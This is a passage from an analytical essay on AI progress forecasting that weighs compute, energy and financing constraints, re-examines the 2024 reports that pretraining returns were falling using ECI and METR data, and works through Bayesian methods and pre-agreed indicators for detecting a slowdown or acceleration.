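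Some evidence from late 2026 suggests that the assumption is failing. METR attributed most of Anthropic's speedup to AI, not to faster growth in training compute. In the main model, progress can accelerate only if compute grows faster or a company moves compute from one use to another. But METR's statement covered only training compute, so growth in experimental compute might have sped up. METR has since published a note by Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a newer paper, which models whether AI's contribution to research could make acceleration self-sustaining.

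### Chips, memory and electricity

In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that developers could probably train a model with about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, and that electricity would be the tightest limit, followed by chips and then data. Supply has since tightened, and the jump in compute rental prices in early 2026 was one sign of this. In December 2025 the memory maker Micron announced that it would stop selling to consumers to supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. PJM, which runs the power grid for 13 American states, pays generators to guarantee supply. Its price for this rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. Its auction for 2027–28 hit a price cap and still fell 6.6 gigawatts short of the target.

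Local opposition may slow construction further. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Developers can build elsewhere, so the usual effect is probably delay.

Finance is tightening as well. According to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), a Hungarian market report from December, companies had issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt that year, including $279 billion from the giant cloud companies, over two and a half times their total for 2025. Over three months, the extra interest that lenders demand for the risk of default rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and by 1.78 points for Oracle. On $10 billion of new debt, CoreWeave's increase would cost $557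 million a year. Higher borrowing costs will affect builders that rely on debt long before they affect Amazon or Google.

High prices show that demand exceeds supply, but this can happen while supply is growing as fast as ever. The trend would slow if the amount of compute grew more slowly, which longer construction times could cause. Suppose compute has been growing fourfold a year, so that each tenfold increase takes about 20 months. If each tenfold increase took a year longer, growth would fall to about 2.4-fold a year, or 62% of its old pace on a logarithmic scale. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a four-month doubling time would then lengthen to six and a half months.

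Companies can also protect research by moving compute away from other uses. Világgazdaság reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and that only 27% of it went to serving paying customers. The rest went to training, research, free users and other uses. Companies can also move compute away from research. If paying customers' share rose from 27% to 45%, the share left for everything else would shrink by a quarter. With compute growing fourfold a year, that would be a one-time delay to research of about two and a half months. Capability would then keep growing at its earlier rate from a slightly lower level, and a forecaster who mistook the delay for a lasting slowdown would predict far too little progress.

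Companies are also introducing substitutes for scarce hardware. Amazon has introduced a new version of its Trainium chip to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. Nvidia and SpaceX have presented a computing platform for data centres in orbit, but the presentation is not evidence that such centres will supply much compute soon.

Some delays have causes other than a shortage of supplies. Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and gave safety as the reason. A forecaster who already expects a chip shortage could easily mistake the resulting gap in releases for the first effect of that shortage.

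### No bottleneck in sight, or limits already reached?

Two assessments published five days apart in November 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, METR looked for four possible limits on progress at Anthropic: algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments, and data. It saw no evidence that any of them would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It added that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, "so we are not confident in our current assessment".

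METR had unusually good evidence for this judgment, including Anthropic's records of how efficiently it used data and compute. But Zvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. So readers can't tell which limits looked closest or what kept changing METR's mind.

The other assessment came from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to review the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 2026 panel of 12. Its first main conclusion, which Smith reprints in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, is that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints", which is moving the frontier toward reasoning and inference compute. According to Constantin, the panel's reasons are a shortage of new, high-quality data and the excessive cost of compute for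 frontier models. The panel thinks further gains will come from letting models reason for longer, improving algorithms and building smaller systems.

The panel's claim is about a method of building AI, while METR's is about results. A company can run short of fresh text for pretraining, move its effort to reinforcement learning and keep improving its models, which is roughly what happened from 2024 onward. The panel didn't predict a plateau, and the last item on its list is that the next five years should be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues. Stanford HAI, the institute that runs AI100, says more directly in its overview of the *2026 AI Index Report* that "AI capability is not plateauing." Its evidence includes a rise from 60% to nearly 100% on SWE-bench Verified, which is weak support because OpenAI found faults in that benchmark.

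The two assessments still disagree about how much room is left. If compute is already too expensive for frontier models, as the panel believes, companies should soon stop increasing it at the old rate, and METR should have seen signs of that in Anthropic's plans. METR's view deserves more weight for the next 12 months because METR had Anthropic's internal data. But its assessment covers only one company, and the constraints that worry the panel would mostly take effect later. OpenAI's spending projections show compute growth slowing around 2028, after the period METR considered.

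## Were the 2024 reports of diminishing pretraining returns a real break?

In November 2024, two years before the AI100 panel, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg all reported within about a week that leading AI companies were getting less than they had hoped from larger models. The reports were about pretraining, but many readers took them to be about AI progress as a whole. They are a good test case because forecasters can now compare them with two years of results.

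### What the three reports claimed

The Information published the first report, about the slowing rate of GPT improvements. It focused on Orion, the large model that OpenAI was building to succeed GPT-4. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes the central passages. In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the last flagship. Employees who tried Orion found it better than GPT-4, but the improvement was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

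Reuters published *OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI* on 11 November 2024. Two days later, Bloomberg added Google and Anthropic to the story in a report that NDTV reprinted as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*.

| Model | Claim | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Orion | Smaller gain than from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | The Information: some employees who had used or tested it |
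| Orion | Possibly no better than earlier models at coding | The Information: one employee |
| Orion | Missed the performance OpenAI wanted, and fell short on coding questions it hadn't trained on | Bloomberg: two people |
| Next Gemini | Below Google's internal expectations | Bloomberg: three people |
| Claude 3.5 Opus | Better than the old Opus, but by less than its size and cost warranted | Bloomberg: one person |
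| Several companies' models | Delays and disappointing results in trying to beat GPT-4 | Reuters: three people |

All of these sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't tell whether the same people spoke to more than one outlet. Reuters also interviewed a dozen scientists, researchers and investors, but they described the promise of newer training techniques, and only the three anonymous sources spoke of disappointing results. None of the three articles included a benchmark score or a claim that AI had stopped improving.

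The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* went further, suggesting that language models have "hit a ceiling". It supports this with a chart on which the scores of open and proprietary models converge on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-4 had already answered about 86% of MMLU's questions correctly in March 2023, so the scores could have converged because the test had little room left to measure improvement. The Decoder also passed on a rumour that Anthropic had halted Claude 3.5 Opus, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that week that the company still planned to release it.

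Orion had matched GPT-4 after only 20% of its training, and Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024) mistakenly concluded that the other 80% was unlikely to add much. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimates that the finished model used ten times GPT-4's compute. If so, Orion had used twice GPT-4's compute at the 20% mark, and its total would still grow fivefold. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, gains follow the logarithm of compute, so the last 80% of training should deliver about 70% of Orion's improvement over GPT-4.

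The main comparison in The Information's article has a similar problem. By tmychow's estimates, GPT-4 used about 80 times as much compute as GPT-3. Under the same formula, with Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, an 80-fold increase cuts a model's prediction error by about 20% and a tenfold increase cuts it by 11%. Orion's improvement over GPT-4 should therefore have been about half the size of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3, even if the scaling law held perfectly. The employees were disappointed, but a smaller jump from a smaller increase in compute doesn't show that returns had fallen.

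### Sutskever, Altman and Amodei

Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year to found Safe Superintelligence, was the best-known source for these reports. Reuters paraphrased him as saying that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In the direct quotations, he called the 2010s "the age of scaling" and said that everyone was now looking for the next thing. He didn't say that AI progress as a whole had slowed, and he gave no figures.

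The remark was more striking because Sutskever had been one of the earliest advocates of scaling. He also had a reason to make it, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, had much less money and computing power than its rivals. TIME's *Is AI progress slowing down?* points out that a breakdown in scaling would help to reduce their advantage. Strange Loop Canon's *Is AI hitting a wall?*, a December essay that concludes it is not, raises the same suspicion about his motive.

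His opponents had interests too. Altman posted "There is no wall" on X that week, after OpenAI had declined to comment on the reports, but he didn't deny any specific claim about Orion. Amodei was more careful in a podcast released on the day of the Reuters article. He said scaling laws were "not laws of the universe" but empirical regularities, bet that they would continue, and listed running out of data among the things that could derail progress. Platformer noted that Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars at the time, but doubted that the company would exaggerate, since many of its staff might be relieved by a slowdown.

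Some OpenAI staff disputed the story more directly. Marketing AI Institute reproduces a 10 November post in which an account called Adam.GPT said that the traditional scaling laws still held and that OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, had added a second dimension of scaling, the time a model spends on an answer. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, had told a conference in October that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer. Poker has fixed rules and a clear winner, so this was weak evidence about language models. Brown also had doubts about traditional scaling, and *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* quotes him asking whether anyone would really train models that cost hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars.

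### Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor's essay

On 18 December 2024 the computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, long-standing critics of claims about scaling, argued in their newsletter article *Is AI progress slowing down?* that it was too early to declare scaling dead. They wrote that very little new information had come out. Developers had already trained GPT-4-class models on most of the easily available text, so everyone knew that further scaling needed new ideas, and nobody had shown that many such ideas had failed. One example they gave was training on YouTube videos themselves rather than on transcripts, which perhaps only Google could try.

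They accepted the reports that companies had trained larger models and not released them, but saw several possible reasons. The training runs might have hit technical trouble, such as difficulty keeping a run going across several data centres when machines fail. The models might not have been enough better than GPT-4 to be worth releasing. Or their developers might still have been trying to improve them by fine-tuning.

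They explained the sudden change of mood mostly by social factors. GPT-4 had finished training more than two years earlier, so "it's just taking a bit longer" was no longer believable. Once one company admitted to problems, the others could too, and o1 let the companies save face by saying they were switching to a better method. They concluded that industry insiders can't see far ahead and that journalists should stop deferring to their forecasts. They estimated that an insider's private knowledge gives an advantage of a few months at most.

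That estimate was about right for Orion. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had finished an initial round of training in September 2024, and the public could try the model the following February. But a few months can matter, as in 2026, when outsiders studying Anthropic needed scores from unreleased models to tell a lasting acceleration from a single jump.

The essay's forecast has also held up well. Narayanan and colleagues expected fast short-term gains from models that spend more computation on each answer, mostly in fields like coding and mathematics where answers are easy to check. They noted that reasoning models still did poorly as agents. On their test of reproducing published research code, o1-mini scored 24%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model, scored 38%. They thought this was fixable because nobody seemed to have trained reasoning models in settings where they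 could run code or search the web and learn from the result. Companies did this in 2025, and the time horizons METR measured rose quickly.

### Orion becomes GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion on 27 February 2025 as GPT-4.5. The scores below are from Epoch AI's extended version of the ECI.

| Model | Released | Reasoning model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | no | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | no | 125.8 |
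| GPT-4o (August version) | August 2024 | no | 128.9 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | yes | 136.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | October 2024 | no | 134.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | yes | 142.3 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | yes | 141.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | no | 137.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | no | 137.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | yes | 146.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | yes | 150.0 |

GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points above GPT-4 and 8.2 above GPT-4o on this index, while GPT-4 had scored 7.2 above GPT-3.5. Bloomberg's claim that Orion was a smaller step than GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 therefore looks wrong, or at least unproven, since the interval for GPT-3.5 alone is 18 points wide. OpenAI also kept working on Orion after its employees spoke to reporters, so GPT-4.5 may have been better than the version they had tried.

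None of this helped GPT-4.5 much, because it arrived ten weeks after o1 and scored 5 points lower. As tmychow recalls, OpenAI showed at the launch that GPT-4.5 improved only slightly on GPT-4o and did worse than o3-mini, which was 50 times cheaper. According to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, it cost developers 15 times as much as GPT-4o for input tokens and ten times as much for output tokens. A month and a half after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model.

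The complaint about coding was accurate. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". Anthropic's model was mid-sized and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Amodei.

The public record at Google and Anthropic also fits the reports. Gemini 2.0 Pro, released in February 2025, scored 135.3, only half a point above the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3 points above the May 2024 Gemini 1.5 Pro. Anthropic never released a Claude 3.5 Opus, and its next Opus model, Claude Opus 4, came out in May 2025. But Google recovered quickly, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 144.0 about two months after Gemini 2.0 Pro.

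### GPT-5 and the return of larger models

Each numbered GPT model before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the previous one. Epoch AI's central estimate is that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used about three times as much as GPT-4 and much less than GPT-4.5. Sceptics took this as a sign that scaling was over.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) offers a different explanation. Until 2024, companies spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, the stages that follow it. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a company that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million,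 keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same result.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and the compute for experiments, because testing on a large model is slow and rival companies were pressing it, particularly in coding. Epoch AI is inferring this from outside the company, and the figure of ten rests on limited data. It also estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so a smaller final training run didn't mean the company was cutting back.

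Companies could scale post-training with little extra compute only for a short time. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and each further increase would then take as much compute as scaling the whole budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that companies would return to larger training runs, and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

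Two months later Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0, almost 8 points above the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training. He wrote that the gain from 2.5 to 3 was as large as the team had ever seen, and that there were "no walls in sight". Google didn't publish measurements that would separate the two contributions. Like Sutskever, Vinyals was an insider with a stake in the question, but he could point to a released model.

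The larger models arrived in 2026, including Claude Mythos Preview, which brought a jump of about 8 ECI points. OpenAI's perplexity series was also still improving late that year. Even allowing for Ord's doubts about how OpenAI measured perplexity, that improvement is hard to reconcile with a pretraining plateau that began in 2024.

### Did the returns to pretraining fall?

Sutskever and Marcus think that pretraining stopped producing worthwhile gains and another method had to take over. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever says the age of scaling ran from roughly 2020 to 2025 and expects a new age of research from 2026. He told the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, that these dates could be off by a few years.

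Marcus made a broader claim in November 2024, when he told TIME that the field had "hit a wall", as he had been warning since 2022, and that "Now it seems like we are stuck." If he meant AI progress in general, he was wrong within weeks, because o1 raised the ECI record by almost 6 points that December. By early 2026, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus was arguing that scaling hadn't led to artificial general intelligence and wouldn't. He cited Altman's bet that there is another architecture to find that would be as big an advance as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also said that Sutskever and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis no longer believed in pure scaling. That may all be true, but his claim about scaling can't be tested against growth rates, because every trend in this debate could continue for years without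 scaling leading to general intelligence.

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, machine-learning researcher Hooker gives a more testable argument. She thinks the link between training compute and performance has become very uncertain, because small models now routinely beat much larger ones. One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B. The two models were released seven months apart, and Llama also scores higher on the ECI, at 116.6 to Falcon's 111.3. Hooker attributes such results to better techniques, including fine-tuning on instructions and training small models to imitate large ones.

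The comparison overstates her case a little. Llama 3 8B has about a twentieth of Falcon's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so the gap in training compute was closer to fivefold. More importantly, a comparison between generations shows that techniques have improved. It doesn't show what happens when a developer keeps the techniques fixed and adds compute, which is what a scaling law describes.

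Meta's Llama 3.1 models come closer to that test, because they differ mainly in size. On the ECI, the 8B, 70B and 405B versions score 115.5, 125.1 and 127.7. The gain per tenfold increase in compute is about 10 points from 8B to 70B and 3.5 from 70B to 405B, which looks like a steep fall in returns. But the intervals around the scores are at least 13 points wide. Meta also trained all three models on the same amount of text, so the scores don't show what a developer gains by increasing model size and data together.

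*How to update if pre-training is dead* offers better evidence for low returns by comparing GPT-4.5 with two Chinese models from mid-2025. One of them, Kimi K2, doesn't use reasoning and had 100 to 200 times less pretraining compute. Allowing for Kimi K2's more efficient design, the post puts GPT-4.5's advantage at 70 to 140 times. Yet Kimi K2 scored 140.4 on the ECI in July 2025, 3 points above GPT-4.5. At the rate of improvement that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, ten months of better algorithms equal about 3 times more compute. After that adjustment, GPT-4.5 still had at least 20 times more effective compute but scored no better. Extra pretraining probably did little for the skills that benchmarks test, and Kimi K2's developers probably aimed their later training much more closely at those skills.

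Growth rates suggest a milder fall. The ECI scores of non-reasoning models have risen by about 6 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024, with a 90% interval of 6 to 11, so the later rate is at the bottom of the range for the earlier one. Returns to pretraining may have fallen by about a quarter, or not at all, and companies' shift of effort towards reasoning would explain some of any fall. The data don't show a plateau, in the sense of growth close to zero.

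The second half of this reading, that another method took over, has much better support. Reasoning models set almost every ECI record from September 2024 onward.

### Did the laws hold while the products disappointed?

tmychow argues that GPT-4.5 performed as it should have. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models in 2024, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, over eight months, too short a time for techniques to have changed much. He fitted the relationship between their pretraining compute and their benchmark scores, and extended it to ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 landed on the line or above it. On this account people were disappointed because OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o and the first reasoning models in the meantime. Each had already delivered some of the improvement that readers expected to see all at once.

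The test has two weaknesses. The largest Llama model used about a seventh of GPT-4.5's estimated compute, so the line is extrapolated well beyond the data. Also, a reader commented under the post that post-training has become more effective over time and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks people watch. If OpenAI's post-training was better than Meta's, GPT-4.5 could have reached the line with a weaker base model. Only the base models' scores would settle this, and OpenAI hadn't published them.

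Scaling laws also describe only how well a model predicts text, which isn't the same as how useful customers find it. A model can improve on schedule and still fail at coding questions, particularly if it saw too little code in training, as two of Bloomberg's sources said of Orion. That would explain why some staff insisted that the laws held while colleagues found Orion disappointing. It doesn't fully explain Claude 3.5 Opus, which reportedly improved less than it should have for its size, because Anthropic's researchers presumably knew what their own scaling laws predicted, though that report rests on one anonymous Bloomberg source.

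For Orion, this reading fits best, provided that "the laws held" means only that a tenfold increase in compute produced about the usual amount of general improvement. Even so, the increase had become poor value for money.

### Did engineering trouble cause a pause?

Reuters reported that training runs can last for months on complicated hardware and may fail along the way, and that researchers may not know the results until the end. It also mentioned power shortages. OpenAI later confirmed part of this account. Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, so the company had to train it across several. OpenAI had been aiming for a tenfold jump, and Tootoonchian thought the next one would need better ways to keep a run going when machines fail.

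If these engineering problems had only delayed Orion, it should have met the original expectations when OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5, but it didn't. OpenAI had also finished the first round of training two months before the reports, so the trouble employees described was with the model's abilities. Engineering problems could explain why GPT-4.5 came out nearly two years after GPT-4, but not why OpenAI retired it so soon.

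This reading fits Google better, since its Gemini line stalled at 2.0 and had recovered by spring 2025. But nobody outside the company knows whether Google fixed an engineering fault, found better data, or added reasoning, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had and Gemini 2.0 Pro didn't.

### Was there no slowdown at all?

Altman's "There is no wall" was true of the frontier as a whole. The best ECI score rose from 136.4 in September 2024 to 154.0 in November 2025. Epoch AI later dated the acceleration to April 2024, seven months before the reports of a slowdown. The 90% interval for that date, March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before the reports.

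It was less true of Altman's own product line. OpenAI had trained a model that it hoped would be a major step, but its cheaper models beat it. The same thing seemed to happen with GPT-5. Landymore writes in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that GPT-5 made only marginal gains and revived talk of a wall, until Gemini 3 restored some faith in November. GPT-5 beat o3 by 3.2 points in under four months, a rate of about 10 points a year. That was below the trend since 2024 and above the trend before it, but the rate comes from a single pair of models. Because of its name, some people may have judged GPT-5 against a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute, which OpenAI hadn't built.

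Wiblin says companies moved from pretraining to training on human feedback, and then to reasoning and longer thinking time, as the returns to each fell. This describes 2024 well, but it also means a report of falling returns to one method is always compatible with both continued growth and a coming stall.

### What a forecaster could have known in November 2024

Neither the ECI nor METR's chart existed when the reports came out. But a forecaster with today's scores for the models released by then would have seen a hint of an acceleration and no sign of a slowdown. Those models set seven records, from GPT-3.5 to o1-mini. With a bend on 8 April 2024, the fitted slope rises from about 4 points a year to about 21, and F is about 9. For seven points, F has to exceed 7.7 if the date was fixed beforehand, and a good deal more if the date was found by searching.

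Scores rose during 2024 even without reasoning models, from 126.6 for Claude 3 Opus in February to 134.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October. On METR's older suite, the time horizon rose from 6.6 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo in April to 30 minutes for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Progress had been nearly flat in the year after GPT-4, when the record score rose by less than a point, but that period ended before newspapers reported diminishing returns.

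The unreleased models would have added little to a formal test. Even if each of the three had come with a measured low score, they would have provided only three observations of a possible break. In the earlier worked example, three releases spread over five months after a halving give a change of only 1.7 standard errors when the old line has to be estimated. Three models from the same autumn would give less information about a slope, and they couldn't distinguish a lasting slowdown from a one-off loss or a pause.

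Amodei expected the cost of training a leading model to rise a thousandfold, from about $100 million in 2024 to $100 billion within years. At the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Cottier and colleagues had measured, that would take about eight years. Revenue was growing faster than training costs, so budgets weren't about to run out. But a developer comparing Orion with o1 could see that a point of improvement cost far more through pretraining, and would have been right to take this as a warning about that method.

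Estimates of the total stock of text were reassuring, but they couldn't reveal a shortage of good code, which was what OpenAI's researchers were complaining about. Villalobos and colleagues had just moved their central date for running out of public text to 2028, and Epoch AI had argued in August 2024 that scaling could continue to 2030. Llama 3 had used about a twentieth of the estimated stock, although Reuters reported that models had exhausted all the easily accessible data in the world.

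The November reports did well as forecasts about particular products. They were right about the coding weakness, and one of Bloomberg's sources correctly expected Orion in early 2025. But they would have been a bad basis for predicting the whole frontier. The table starts from o1-mini's score in September 2024 and extends it to November 2025.

| Forecast | ECI record in November 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|
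| Plateau | 136.4 | 17.6 too low |
| Old rate of 8.3 points a year halves | 141.4 | 12.6 too low |
| Old rate continues | 146.3 | 7.7 too low |
| Actual result (Gemini 3 Pro) | 154.0 | |

Even a forecaster who ignored the reports would have been almost 8 points too low, because she would have extended a rate that had probably already ended.

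## How much evidence should change a forecast, and what can be agreed in advance?

A forecaster who read the November 2024 reports didn't have to choose between ignoring them and throwing out her trend line. She could have put a probability on a slowdown and adjusted it as evidence came in. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for such adjustments, works with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

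The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if growth has slowed than if it hasn't.

In this illustrative example, the ECI has been gaining 15 points a year, and the forecaster sees a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that the slope has just halved to 7.5. Her forecasts for six months ahead typically miss by 2.5 points. If the misses follow a normal distribution, the likelihood ratio is

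LR = exp(d·(s − d/2) / σ²)

Here d is the shortfall that a halving would cause, s is the shortfall she observes, and σ is her typical miss. After six months, d is 3.75 points. If the record is 3.75 points below the old line, the ratio is about 3 and the probability of a halving rises from 10% to about 25%. If the record is exactly on the old line, the probability falls to 3.5%. A shortfall of 1.9 points, midway between the two predictions, leaves the probability at 10%.

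After a year, the expected shortfall is 7.5 points. How confident she should then be in a halving depends on how her forecast error grows.

| | Six months | One year, error constant | One year, error grows as in a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall | 3.75 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Typical error | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.1 | 90 | 9.5 |
| Probability of a halving | 25% | 91% | 51% |

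The same chart can therefore justify near-certainty or even odds that the trend is ending, depending on how the errors are assumed to behave. If they follow a random walk, where each shock carries over to every later model, the second half-year is a separate test as strong as the first, and the two likelihood ratios of 3.1 multiply to about 9.5. If the error stays the same size over time, the expected shortfall doubles while the noise doesn't grow, so the evidence becomes far stronger.

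A forecaster should choose between these assumptions before the readings arrive, because afterwards she can pick the one that suits her. Her own past forecasts can help her choose, since under a random walk her one-year misses would be about 1.4 times as large as her six-month ones. If she has too few forecasts to tell, she can give each assumption equal weight. The combined ratio is then about 20, and the probability of a halving is 69%.

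The example also leaves out other explanations for a low score. Suppose she had given a 10% chance to a one-off loss of 3.75 points, with growth continuing at the old rate. With a constant error, the probability of a halving after a year would be 71% instead of 91%.

### Where the 10% comes from

A forecaster can base a prior on the record of past breaks. The ECI covers about five years and METR's time horizon almost eight, and neither series contains a known lasting slowdown. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of one in the next year by adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a slowdown and one without. It gives 1 in 7 for the ECI and about 1 in 10 for the time horizon. The two series overlap, so they don't add up to 13 years of evidence.

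This record may make slowdowns look rarer than they are, since most of the curves that Epoch AI compared couldn't represent one. The prior for a slowdown should also depend on the date, and should be higher for 2028 than for 2027 because OpenAI's spending projections show compute growth slowing around 2028.

The next table gives the time until the probability of a halving reaches 90%, if the shortfall grows exactly as a halving predicts.

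| Prior probability | Error constant | Error grows as in a random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 months | 32 months |
| 10% | 12 months | 23 months |
| 30% | 10 months | 16 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 12 months |

People who start at 2% and 50% reach the same conclusion within six months of each other if the error is constant, but if it follows a random walk, they can disagree for almost two years without either reasoning badly.

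### When a false alarm costs more than a late one

Acting on a slowdown makes sense once its probability exceeds

p = F / (F + L)

where F is the cost of a false alarm and L is the cost of missing a real slowdown. Suppose a company has borrowed to build data centres, and an unexpected slowdown would cost it three times as much as building too little. Its threshold is 25%, which the example reaches after six months. A government office that prepares for dangerous AI systems has the opposite problem. If it relaxes because of a false alarm, it may be unprepared when those systems arrive, whereas a late alarm only means that it spent too much on precautions. If the first mistake is nine times as costly, its threshold is 90%, and it should wait for one to two years of evidence.

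For an acceleration, by contrast, failing to prepare would hurt the office more than preparing unnecessarily, so it should start preparing at a probability of 10%. It can still use the same standards of proof for a slowdown and an acceleration, because the standards determine the probability and the harm from each kind of mistake determines when to act. A forecaster who publishes only "the trend has broken" or "the trend is intact" has chosen a threshold for all her readers, so she should publish the probability too and let them apply their own.

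### Todd's five indicators

People can also agree in advance which observations would change their minds. In spring 2026, after discussing whether Claude Mythos Preview was the start of an acceleration, Todd listed five things to watch over the next three months.

Todd gave a number for only one of them. He expected Mythos Preview to have a time horizon of about 6 hours at 80% success, which he said would be six months of progress in two. Its measured time horizon was about 3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had managed about 1 hour two months earlier, and a four-month doubling time would have raised that to only 1.4 hours. Mythos Preview was therefore about one doubling ahead of the trend, but Todd hadn't said how to interpret a result between the trend and 6 hours.

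His second indicator was whether the next one or two big models would also beat the ECI trend. On Epoch AI's index they apparently didn't. In August the AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year, the same rate as before. On Anthropic's version of the index, growth has nearly doubled since October 2025. Todd had said he would watch Anthropic's index most closely because he thought it put more weight on coding agents, but in his list he wrote only "ECI".

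The third indicator was whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing at its faster rate or slow to OpenAI's. In August, the AI Futures Project still described Anthropic's growth as tenfold a year, but expected it to slow soon and used five- to sevenfold in its model.

Todd also hoped for better estimates of uplift, meaning how many times more people get done with AI than without it. Researchers have since produced several estimates that disagree widely. Kwa started from an eightfold rise in merged code. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the other half, a standard economic formula converts that rise into an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Epoch AI used AI judges to estimate how long software engineers' work would have taken without AI. The results suggested growing uplift up to mid-2026, but Epoch AI says they fall short of causal evidence.

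A controlled experiment would be better, but AI has become so popular that it is hard to run one. METR (2026) pays software developers $50 an hour to do tasks they choose themselves, half of them without AI. Many developers no longer want to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The experiment therefore misses the people and tasks that AI probably helps most. The AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo treats the low end of METR's result, 1.04, as roughly a lower bound for coding, and his own estimate is 2. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 12 in October. These figures cover different kinds of work at different dates, so the true range is narrower than it looks, but the indicator is still inconclusive.

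The last indicator was whether computing power would keep getting more expensive, after a 30% rise in four months. Todd reasoned that an H100, a common AI chip, rented for about $2 an hour but could run about ten AI workers at GPT-5's level. If AI workers became as useful as office workers paid $50 an hour, the rent could rise a lot. SemiAnalysis's index of chip rental prices, a source listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, tracks the rent, but a shortage of memory chips would also raise it.

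All five indicators test for an acceleration, so if all had come out negative, Todd could have concluded that the old trend was continuing, but not that it was ending.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published commitments on managing the risks of its models, contains a threshold for faster progress. The February 2026 version described AI compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explains that this could mean either that capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In April, the company specified the first meaning.

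The wording made a large practical difference. In February, the median Anthropic researcher reported that Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. By the researchers' own account, then, the second meaning was satisfied eight months before METR found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast.

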